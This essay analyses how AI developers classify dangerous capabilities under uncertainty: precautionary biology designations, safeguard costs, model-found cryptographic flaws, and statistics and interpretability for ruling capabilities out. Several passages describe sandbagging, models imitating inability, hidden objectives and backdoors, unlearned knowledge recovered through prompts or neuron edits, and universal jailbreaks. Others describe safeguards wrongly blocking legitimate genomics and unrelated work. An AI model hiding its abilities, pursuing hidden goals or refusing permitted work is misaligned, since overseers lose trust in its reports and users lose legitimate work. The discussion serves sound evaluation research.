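In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) classified it as High in biology and chemistry, the level for models that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and called the decision precautionary.

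The test results were mixed. The model did no better than its predecessors on 350 questions about fixing virology experiments. It scored higher than OpenAI's other models on open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but lower than the median expert. It correctly answered four of ten hard questions that depended on searching the literature, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought it could considerably help people who already had laboratory experience, though its mistakes could delay even semi-experienced users by months.

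OpenAI reasoned that its previous models were already close to the High level, and that several small improvements could together raise a model to it. This reasoning avoids the shifting baseline described earlier, in which each release looks harmless compared with the previous one.

AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* says that the model performed similarly to past models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests. If so, the classification may have reflected greater caution about similar evidence rather than a large change in ability. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on biosecurity, called the classification a significant step. Fortune (2025) quotes a defender of the decision who thought it "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards.

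OpenAI trained the model to refuse to help with weapons and to withhold detailed, actionable help with biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model checked those for dangerous content. OpenAI could also ban users, and it was building a programme to give vetted researchers a less restricted version. Before launch, the UK's AISI found seven universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI patched them all.

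OpenAI also ran a trial in which novices gained no large benefit from the model. The trial was designed to test the safeguards, so it reveals little about the model without them and could not have justified lifting the designation. The system card describes no way to reverse the designation. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains only a general commitment to reassess safeguards when new evidence emerges.

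### What happened to the designations

Neither company appears to have withdrawn its designation. OpenAI also treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High, again without definitive evidence. At Anthropic, the protections became standard. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the February 2026 policy as calling for them in essentially all of the company's later models. Anthropic's public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) lists no reversal up to May 2026, although it might not record one for a single model.

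Anthropic now calls its thresholds for known and new chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2.

| Model | Date | CB-1 or its predecessor | CB-2 or its predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Not ruled out | Ruled out |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Treated as reached | Not reached |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Judged to be reached | Not reached, "with some uncertainty" |
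| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Treated as reached | Not reached |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Already reached by Mythos 5.1 | Not reached |

By September 2026 Anthropic was no longer relying on precaution alone for the lower threshold. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 states that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. This doesn't show that Opus 4 could have done so 16 months earlier. Better models arrived before Anthropic published an answer for Opus 4, and the question lost its practical importance.

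Anthropic has been less strict about the higher threshold. In 2025, it applied safeguards when it could not rule out a capability. In 2026, it classified Mythos 5.1 as below CB-2 despite being uncertain whether that was true. The difference may be justified, for example by more expensive safeguards, but the harm above the higher threshold is also greater, which lowers the break-even probability. Under a declared default, the company would have to explain why it applied different standards.

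Anthropic relied on a comparison with Mythos 5.1 to classify Opus 5.5. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the two models differed only modestly and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. If Anthropic misclassified Mythos 5.1, it probably misclassified Opus 5.5 too.

Anthropic had teams work with Mythos 5.2 on safe substitutes for weapons research, including one that involved viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new or important an idea was.

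Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model did not reach CB-2 but asks what higher number would have changed the verdict. He expects someone to eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures, and he is not convinced that this method would catch such a step change in advance. The exercise supports his doubt, because teams reported significant operational problems, some of which came from the product and its tools rather than the model. Under METR's guidelines, testers would fix such problems before counting the result as a failure.

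These cases are a poor sample for judging how well precaution works. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to publicise them, and there is no comparable record of models released without extra safeguards when the company could not rule out dangerous capabilities. Both companies also had safeguards ready, so caution took less effort than it would for a developer starting from nothing. Nobody can tell whether the safeguards prevented an attack.

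### What the safeguards cost users

For 2025, Anthropic reported only that its classifiers needed a moderate amount of extra computation and should wrongly block a narrow range of traffic. OpenAI published figures for its reasoning monitor on a set of deliberately difficult examples. Of the conversations the monitor flagged, 65% were dangerous, and it caught 84% of all the dangerous ones. OpenAI had knowingly accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangerous conversations.

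Ordinary traffic is easier to judge, but it contains far fewer dangerous requests. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 biology conversations are dangerous, and the monitor catches 8 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag about 108 conversations, 93% of them harmless.

Later figures help show how much value users lose to this kind of safeguard, although they come from models whose dangerous abilities were better established. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. When a user was blocked, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. If that answer was worth 80% as much as one from Fable 5, users lost on average at most 1% of the product's value.

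This loss falls unevenly, which an average does not show. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking Fable 5 to help rewrite a widely used genomics program in another programming language. The safeguards blocked the request immediately. In *Do something interesting with Fable 5.2*, Turner (2026) was impressed by the newer model but warned that anyone doing real biology with it would probably be blocked.

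The best measure of performance lost to safeguards comes from Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights but different safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench because its cyber safeguards interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Safeguards can also delay access. Nine weeks passed between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and the general release of Fable 5, a model of the same class, though ordinary development may explain part of that. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two months later the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Either most of the original blocks were unnecessary, or Anthropic decided to accept more risk.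 In both cases, it could make the change quickly because it ran the service itself.

Some users can apply for fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to seek access to Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited Astra's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. Such programmes reduce the drawbacks of a cautious default, but mostly for institutions that can pass the checks. In 2025 Anthropic offered exemptions only to organisations it already had a relationship with, which was little help to new laboratories or independent researchers.

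### The cryptographic weaknesses

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms.

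They see no immediate threat to the public. US agencies were less consistent. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that three federal bodies said in a statement that they found no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency described a significant one in a separate notice the same day.

Company test lists had included cryptography, but not the ability to find unknown flaws in algorithms that experts have studied for years. OpenAI's hacking tests for ChatGPT agent, for example, included cryptography challenges, but their designers had built in solutions for the model to find. A good or bad result on these challenges could therefore be weak evidence of whether a model can find unknown flaws.

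A public warning came in July 2026, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how researchers using Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that the work on HAWK took about 60 hours. Neither attack affected systems in use.

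Before that warning, a rule that presumed untested capabilities absent would have required nothing, while a rule that presumed them present would have required safeguards against new cryptographic attacks only if someone had thought to name such attacks. After July, a rule that extended demonstrated abilities to comparable models could have required every leading developer to test its models against deployed algorithms and plan how to handle the results.

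Developers could have prepared for finding a flaw, though no rule would have let them identify which algorithms were weak. HAWK was designed to resist quantum computers, and the December findings don't affect the official US standards for such cryptography, so the July result gave little indication of where the later flaws would be. Both companies are now moving their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They haven't disclosed when they made their discoveries, so it is unclear how much time they would have gained by starting earlier.

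Safeguards on a released product would also have come too late, because the sensitive information existed as soon as a test succeeded. For capabilities like this one, the rule has to apply during testing. A developer should decide before testing starts who may see the results, where to store them and whom to warn.

### Three versions of the rule

Regulators could presume a capability absent until someone demonstrates it, present until testers rule it out, or present if a comparable model has it.

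| Case | Absent until shown | Present until ruled out | Present if comparable models have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and known weapons, May 2025 | No extra safeguards | Safeguards | No extra safeguards, unless another model had already crossed |
| Mythos 5.1 and new weapons, September 2026 | No extra safeguards | Safeguards, unless Anthropic's uncertain judgement counts as ruling it out | No extra safeguards |
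| New cryptographic attacks, before July 2026 | Nothing | Safeguards, if the capability was on the list | Nothing |
| New cryptographic attacks, after July 2026 | Safeguards only for a model that had shown the ability | Safeguards, if the capability was on the list | Safeguards for every comparable model |

Presuming that a capability is absent until it is shown is the least burdensome rule when most suspicions are wrong. But it gives developers a reason not to test for the capability, and it would have left Opus 4 without ASL-3 protections just as the evidence was becoming more worrying.

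Presuming that a model has a capability gives developers a reason to test for it. This presumption works best for capabilities that are dangerous enough to have a low break-even probability. In the earlier example that probability was 2%, so safeguards would be justified if an unclear test left a 25% chance that the model had the capability.

The comparison version needs less testing, and Anthropic already uses something like it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) explains that Sonnet 5.5 got stronger cyber safeguards than earlier Sonnets because its cyber abilities were comparable to those of Opus 5. However, the comparison version can't identify the first model to gain an ability. It also depends on developers sharing what they find, since OpenAI can't extend an unpublished Anthropic result to its own models.

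Comparisons between models are less reliable for clearing a model, which is how Anthropic used one with Opus 5.5, because two models with similar scores can still differ in the one skill that matters. As with the continuity rule, assessors should apply one model's results to another more readily when those results show danger than when they show safety.

### Why the list has to be bounded

A rule that a model is presumed to have a capability until testers show otherwise cannot cover everything the model might conceivably do. Nobody could test for all of it, so every model would remain under suspicion indefinitely. Dangerous and harmless models would then be subject to the same safeguards.

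Even a finite list of capabilities can be too long. Suppose testers fail to clear a harmless model on 5% of the capabilities they check, and the errors are independent. Then 40% of harmless models would fail at least one check if the list had 10 capabilities, and 92% would if it had 50.

OpenAI's framework offers a way to limit the list. The company tracks a capability if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Four of these are sensible conditions for a presumption, but measurability is not, for the reason given earlier. Dropping measurability would make it easier to include some of OpenAI's research categories, such as autonomous replication and undermining safeguards, if they met the other four conditions.

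The list should also grow to include any capability that a model demonstrates and that meets the four conditions, and any for which outside experts can describe a credible route to severe harm. The July results would have added new attacks on cryptographic algorithms. Removing a capability should require a published reason. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's February 2026 policy dropped radiological and nuclear weapons, which its 2025 threshold had covered.

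### A combined rule

The three versions work better together, with the presumption depending on what assessors know.

| Situation | Presumption | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| On the list, and a test was unclear | Present | Apply safeguards before release |
| On the list, and nobody has run an available test | Present | Run the test or apply safeguards |
| On the list, but no informative test exists | Present if the expected loss exceeds the cost of safeguards | Apply safeguards that it can later loosen, and keep the weights private |
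| Shown by a comparable model, whether or not it is on the list | Present | Match the safeguards that the other model needs |
| Not on the list, and no comparable model has shown it | Absent | Search for unexpected abilities before release and report any that meet the conditions for the list |

A model should count as comparable if it scores at least about as well as the model that showed the ability on the most closely related tests, with similar tools and computation. As under the continuity rule, developers should compare a new model with the one that showed the ability, not just with its immediate predecessor.

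The search for unlisted abilities can't be exhaustive, so the rule should specify how much searching is required. For example, a developer might have to give specialists from several fields two weeks with a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. This would be a modest requirement for a large company, and it might have led testers to examine cryptography sooner.

A presumption also needs a deadline for review. After six months, the developer should state publicly whether it now considers the capability present, absent or still unresolved, and give its evidence. For Opus 4, that would have been November 2025. If the question had still been open, the safeguards would have stayed, but Anthropic would have had to explain which test was missing and whether anyone was building it.

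## What could show that a presumed capability is absent

A rule that presumes a capability is present until testers rule it out has to specify what would count as ruling it out. Anthropic never did so for Claude Opus 4. This is hard because the claim that some method would make the model do X is almost impossible to refute. One success proves it, but even after a thousand failures, an untried prompt, tool or training method might still work.

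The usual definition of a capability has the same problem. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account in which a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". When a model fails, testers can't see whether it would have succeeded with better help.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example of a misleading test failure. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw. Another team, Project Naptime, then built better tools around the same model, which exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and 100% in several. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

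### Making the claim smaller

A release decision depends on what particular people could do with a model over a particular period, and a test can come much closer to settling that. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. An inability argument is a safety case claiming that a system could not cause the harm in question even without safeguards. Each claim in the template names an attacker, a type of attack and a target. For example, a developer might argue that its model can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure.

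Adding a budget and a date makes the claim testable.

| Part | Open claim | Bounded claim |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Exploit software flaws | Exploit any of 40 specified flaws in a test network |
| Actor | Anyone | One technical non-expert who is good at using AI |
| Budget | Unlimited | $1,000 and two weeks |
| Date | Ever | Before June 2027, with tools available by then |

A developer could make its claim easier to defend by choosing a weak attacker or a tiny budget, so the adversary rule should set the bounds. The claim should also rest on a varied set of tasks. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite, so failure on any one task is weak evidence about a model's general skill.

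### How much a negative test changes the probability

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have a capability, and a test detects it in 80% of those, with no false alarms. The test gives a negative result for the 20 models it misses and the 900 without the capability, so 20 of the 920 models with negative results have the capability, or about 2.2%. If the test detects 90%, the share falls to 10 of 910, or about 1.1%.

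With the 2% break-even point from the earlier example, safeguards are still worthwhile after the first test but not after the second. In this example, the test's detection rate, which statisticians call its power, therefore determines whether to keep the safeguards. The rate a developer needs depends on how likely the capability was before testing.

| Probability before the test | Detection rate needed to bring it below 2% |
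|---|---|
| 5% | 61% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 25% | 94% |
| 50% | 98% |

Assessors who presume a capability is present should not set its starting probability to 100% in this calculation. If all 1,000 models had the capability, every model that passed would have it too, so no test result could lower the probability. The starting probability should come from evidence, such as how similar models performed. The presumption determines what the developer must do.

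Assessors will often be unsure of the detection rate. If it is equally likely to be 90% or 50%, they should use the average, 70%, which leaves a 3.2% probability that the capability is present.

A second test helps most when it can find what the first one misses. If two independent tests each detect 80% of capable models and neither finds the capability, the probability that the model has it would fall from 10% to 0.4%. But if 15% of capable models would pass undetected by both tests, the probability falls only to 1.7%. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* records this kind of objection to its own safety case, because two of its claims rely on the same proxy tests.

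### What sixty failures show

If a model succeeds on 5% of its attempts, the chance that 60 independent attempts all fail is 0.95^60, or just under 5%. If all 60 fail, a tester can therefore put the 95% upper limit on the success rate at about 5%. After n failures and no successes, the limit is about 3/n.

*Missing data as data* credits this rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require the rule when a suspected side effect did not appear in trials. For example, if none of 3,000 patients had liver failure, the drug might still cause it in up to one patient in 1,000.

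The limit applies to a single attempt, but attackers can try repeatedly. At a 5% success rate, someone with ten independent attempts would have a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that this chance is below 5%, testers would need nearly 600 failed attempts with no successes.

The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, which is often false for AI agents. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), agents that failed a security task usually failed it again because they repeated similar mistakes. Feedback from the first run raised the success rate on those tasks by 5 to 7 percentage points. McFadyen and colleagues gave each model five runs at each of 12 maths problems. If a model had failed all 60 runs, and the five runs at each problem always ended the same way, there would be only 12 independent results and the upper limit would be 22%.

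Testers also shouldn't count interrupted runs as failures. In *CyberGym-E2E*, more than half of Claude Opus's runs reached the cost limit and stopped early.

Even with enough independent attempts, the limit applies only to attempts like the testers' own. On AISI's simulated network attack, a thousand failures at 10 million tokens would have put the upper limit on the success rate at 0.3%, but that limit does not apply to an attacker who can use the 30 million or more tokens that success required. When a study reports that a drug caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises doctors to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. An AI assessor should similarly ask which tools, prompts and budgets the testers used.

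A refusal can also look like an inability. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a developer's report on a multilingual open model, describes testing both the versions intended for release and versions altered to no longer refuse requests. The testers work in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, so they could still miss a dangerous answer that the model gives only in another language.

### Measuring a test's power

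Testers can estimate their detection rate by planting abilities, as in the password experiments. A separate team would prepare some models that hide a known ability and others that lack it, and testers would examine them without knowing which are which. If they find the ability in all 20 of 20 models that hide it, the 95% lower limit on their detection rate is about 86%. Finding it in 15 out of 15 would be just enough to show the 82% detection rate needed with a 10% starting probability. If they missed one, they would need to find it in 23 out of 24.

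These figures hold only if the models hide the ability in different ways, because testing 20 copies with the same lock provides little more evidence than testing one. Testers also can't plant an ability that no available model has, so they would have to use an easier version of the task. Natural failures may be harder to overcome than planted ones.

The other method is to check past verdicts. A developer would list every capability it had judged absent and check whether anyone later got the same model to do the task within the stated budget. The share of wrong verdicts estimates the probability that a capability is present despite a negative test, so the developer wouldn't need to know the starting probability or the detection rate. However, showing that this share is below 2% would take about 150 verdicts with no errors, for example on 15 capabilities in each of ten models.

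No developer appears to have published a systematic check of this kind. The Naptime result is one of the clearest individual corrections, but it covers only one model and one skill. AISI's tests with larger budgets come close to one, but they didn't include a review of anyone's release decisions.

Readers also cannot check a claim if the original report omits the model version, tools or budget. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audits academic papers in five applied fields for the information readers need to interpret such claims.

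Later use will reveal only some of the errors in these verdicts. Attackers rarely publish their methods, and researchers may lose interest in a model once a better one appears. Drug regulators have a similar problem with patients' voluntary reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale, and their guidance advises against calculating frequencies from those reports. AI developers should therefore pay outside teams to re-examine a random sample of old verdicts rather than rely on users to report mistakes.

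### Can evaluations ever set an upper bound?

In their second paper, Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on what a model can do, because testers can't tell whether they have elicited its best performance. They add that a model failing at part of a task might learn the missing skill from material in its prompt.

They keep their exception for misuse, where evaluators only have to outdo attackers. They think evaluators can do this in principle, but that current evaluations very probably miss important threats or fail to draw out the model's full capabilities. Evaluators lose their advantage if attackers get the weights, so a developer that relies on that advantage has to include its security against theft in its evidence.

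This concession makes a bounded claim about misuse testable. It doesn't help when the concern is a model acting on its own, which might also fail the test on purpose.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a version of this objection. If a model exactly imitates a weaker one, no behavioural test can tell them apart, so anyone who infers inability from behaviour alone must assume that the model is cooperating. The theorem establishes that a perfect imitation exists for a sufficiently perceptive model, but it leaves open whether the model could work it out, so it doesn't show that real models can do this. Imperfect imitations may still leave traces.

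Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, worry conversely that researchers find hidden abilities and motives too easily. They compare research on scheming (an AI covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers don't want) with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. Researchers were impressed when the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Then Herb Terrace recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

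Summerfield and colleagues find similar problems in studies of AI, including a reliance on anecdotes and a lack of control conditions. In one well-known study of sandbagging, models underperformed after researchers told or trained them to, so the result might show only that models follow instructions. In a study of cheating at chess, the definition of a hack included unexpected moves that might be meant to confuse the opponent, so an ordinary bad move could count as a hack.

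If assessors take a high score as evidence that a model has a presumed capability and a low score as evidence that the model is hiding it, no result could ever count in favour of absence. Assessors who suspect sandbagging should therefore make a prediction they can test, for instance that scores will rise after fine-tuning on good examples. If the scores don't rise, they should give the suspicion less weight. A model that imitates inability perfectly might survive every such check, so assessors would also want evidence from inside the model, such as its internal activations.

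Summerfield and colleagues call for more rigour because they take the risk of scheming seriously, and they don't argue that scheming is impossible or unlikely. Their criticism limits what should count as evidence for a capability, but it doesn't settle who should bear the burden of proof when the evidence is poor.

A presumption about a capability needs a testable condition for withdrawal. A defender of strict defaults could object that a presumption is a policy, so it doesn't have to be falsifiable. But the presumption of innocence is also a policy, since courts adopt it without claiming that most defendants are innocent, and they still set it aside when guilt is proved beyond reasonable doubt. A presumption about a capability that has no such condition is a permanent restriction, and its supporters should defend it as one.

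Barnett and Thiergart propose halting development over unjustified assumptions. If no behavioural test can show that a model is incapable of causing harm autonomously, the halt could last until someone invents a different kind of evidence. They may consider that the right outcome, but a regulator adopting the rule should say so in advance.

### Listing and answering the doubts

An inability argument makes the case for withdrawing the presumption easier to examine because it breaks the claim into steps, as in the template by Goemans and colleagues. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) assess this template using Assurance 2.0, a method in which reviewers search for doubts about each step.

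A critic can contradict the claim that a capability is absent directly, for instance by pointing to a user who got the model to do the task. They can challenge the evidence, for instance because the test software was broken. Or they can accept the evidence but deny that the claim follows, perhaps because the proxy tasks were much harder than a real attack.

The template lists eight doubts, and Barrett and colleagues estimated the probability that each one holds.

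| Doubt | Answer suggested in the template | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of attack may do harm before monitors notice | Left to the full safety case | 71% |
| Developers have strong reasons not to shut a model down | Left to the full safety case | 67% |
| Governments may keep serious attack methods secret | Work with national security agencies | 69% |
| Evaluators may choose tasks the model does badly on | Outside review of the tasks | 66% |
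| Combined scores may miss real-world ability | Outside review of the tasks | 68% |
| Others may have better elicitation methods and not disclose them | More cautious thresholds | 62% |
| Attackers may have better data for fine-tuning | More cautious thresholds | 73% |
| The model may hide its ability even after fine-tuning | Watch for sudden jumps within a model family | 19% |

The probabilities are weak evidence. Barrett and colleagues got them from 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini playing experts such as economists and policy analysts. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but instances of one model can all make the same mistake. The list is more useful, since a critic can see which answers are missing and object to the others.

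Assurance 2.0 has a strict default. If reviewers can neither confirm nor refute a doubt about a claim, that claim and every claim that depends on it remain unsupported. The developer can still proceed with a minor doubt unresolved, but must openly assess and accept the risk.

Barrett and colleagues recommend three rounds of criticism, first by the team that wrote the case, then by colleagues outside the team, and finally by outsiders. They cite an outside review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* also records each doubt's status and severity. One open, high-severity doubt is that tools and memory might give a model stealth abilities that the tested version lacked.

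Such a list is hard to turn into one overall probability. Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of the cyber argument that had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed to be about 99.3% confident in each component. They doubt that developers can reach that level of confidence, especially when predicting how people will behave.

The requirement is less severe than it appears when the question is whether a capability is present, because a model can be harmless even if its safety case is flawed. Suppose the probability that the capability is present starts at 10%, a sound argument would rule the capability out, and a flawed one would leave the probability at 10%. If the argument has a 5% chance of being flawed, the probability falls to 0.5%. To reduce the probability from 10% to 2%, the developer would need 80% confidence in the argument,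 or about 97% confidence in each component if the argument depends on seven independent ones.

Even these figures are more useful for comparing arguments than as the sole basis for a decision. The creators of Assurance 2.0 say the absolute values mean little. In a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, only one of 19 safety practitioners viewed quantitative confidence methods positively, while 13 viewed them negatively.

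### A template for withdrawal

A harmless example shows what a complete condition could contain. Suppose an amateur crossword competition presumes that entrants could get a free chatbot to write their puzzles, so it makes finalists write one under supervision. The organisers publish this condition for dropping the requirement:

| Part | Condition |
|---|---|
| Task | Write a 15-by-15 cryptic crossword that two professional editors would print unchanged |
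| Model | The current free version, with web search and a tool for running code |
| Actor | One amateur who is good at using chatbots |
| Budget | $100 and a weekend, enough for five full attempts |
| Probabilities | 10% before testing; supervision is worth its cost above 2% |
| Attempts | 300 puzzles on different themes, with no success; interrupted runs don't count |
| Detection rate | Outside testers find the ability in all of 20 models that hide it in different ways |
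| Doubts | A public list, open to additions for 30 days, with no serious doubt unanswered |
| Decision | A panel with no financial interest in the chatbot |
| Expiry | Six months, or sooner if the model or its tools change |
| Reinstatement | Immediately, if anyone produces a printable puzzle with this model within the budget |

If the chatbot could write a printable puzzle in 1% of independent attempts, 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one. In tests on the planted models, the testers' methods bring out the ability at least 86% of the time. Multiplying the two gives an overall detection rate of about 82%. At that rate, finding no printable puzzle is just enough to reduce the probability that the chatbot has the ability from 10% to 2%. The panel should reject the evidence if the testers miss even one planted model, unless they then test more.

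The organisers have to keep reviewing the evidence after they withdraw the presumption. Feakins and colleagues note that in safety-critical industries, a safety case lasts from the start of development until the system goes out of use. One verified success within the budget is enough to restore supervision, and dropping it again would require a new round of tests. A printable puzzle that cost $500 would not breach the condition, but it would be a good reason to check prices before the six months end.

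## Evidence from inside the model and from its training data

Behavioural tests can't distinguish a model that perfectly imitates inability from one that is truly incapable, but the two might still differ in their activations, the numbers that each layer of a model computes. Training data is also useful evidence, because a model can't have memorised a text it never saw. A developer could use either kind of evidence to argue against a cautious default, but it must first decide which of three claims it is making.

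| Claim | What it means | What it could justify |
|---|---|---|
| The knowledge is absent | Someone would have to teach the model the material | Dropping the presumption, even if the developer publishes the weights |
| The knowledge is present but not expressed | Something in the model blocks the answer | Offering the model as a service, if users can't remove the block |
| The model is disposed not to use it | The model could do harm but tends not to | Letting the model act with less supervision |

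Anthropic's policy treats evidence about a model's ability and evidence about its disposition as separate in an argument that the model won't commit sabotage. For misuse, disposition counts for little once attackers have the weights, because they can retrain the model. Only evidence that the model lacks a capability can rebut a presumption that it has it. Anything that merely blocks the model from giving an answer is a safeguard, and assessors should test it as one.

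### Probes, dictionaries and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. For example, they could record the activations at one layer as a model reads the names of 500 flammable liquids and 500 nonflammable ones, train a probe to separate the two groups, and test it on names they held back. If the probe does no better than chance, the model may still represent the distinction elsewhere or in a form too complicated for a simple classifier to detect. If the probe succeeds, it may have learned something incidental, such as how the names end.

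Even an accurate probe may detect something that the model doesn't use. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) in 16 models. Pushing the activations along a direction taken from a probe worked no better than pushing them in random directions.

A sparse feature dictionary splits a layer's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In 2023, Anthropic researchers split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including one for DNA sequences and another for legal language. An assessor could ask a model about a dangerous subject and check whether a related feature activates. If none does, the model may not be using the concept, or the dictionary may have no feature for it.

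In a causal intervention, researchers change something inside the model and see whether its answers change. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions. When the researchers added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would produce. Turning down a single feature linked to refusal raised it to 93%. Anyone who saw only the 48.1% might have concluded that the model didn't know the answers. However, if an intervention fails to restore the answers, the researchers may have changed the wrong component.

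These methods can also find things that aren't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper reports that probes, dictionaries and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Researchers therefore need to run the same analysis on a random network and check that it finds less there.

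### Knowledge that survives unlearning

Unlearning is training meant to make a finished model forget dangerous material. Shone and Dunlap (2026) conclude in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, reports that some of the unlearned models scored close to 25% on 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, the score expected from guessing among four options. The researchers then removed the option letters and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the full text of each answer. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

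Some unlearning methods scrambled the model's processing whenever it read about cybersecurity. Others seemed to let the model work out the answer and then suppress it in the last layers. In several models, restoring a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons brought back some of the right answers. For two of the methods, removing a single direction of change from the activations raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

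Fine-tuning can show the same thing without any study of neurons. 新智元 also describes a 2024 experiment in which Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned models on some of the facts they had been trained to unlearn, then tested them on others that they could not have deduced from the first set. Accuracy on those other facts recovered to 88% of its original level, which could not have happened if the models had really lost them.

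Prompts alone can sometimes recover information that a model was supposed to have forgotten. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a Microsoft study in which changed questions and strategic prompts exposed information that standard tests suggested was gone. *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports recovery in up to 84.3% of tests. This is the highest figure rather than a typical one, but an attacker would choose the method that works best.

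A low score after unlearning is therefore poor evidence that a model has lost the knowledge. The nine models that didn't rank most of the right answers first may have lost it, or their unlearning may have hidden it better.

### Blind audits

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) also tested internal methods on a planted case. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers, and gave it to four teams that didn't know the objective. Three teams had access to the weights and training data, and all three found the problem. The fourth could only query the model and failed. This suggests that deeper access helps, but the successful teams used several methods, including searches of the training data, so the result doesn't show how much the dictionaries contributed. The exercise included no clean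 model, so it couldn't measure false alarms either.

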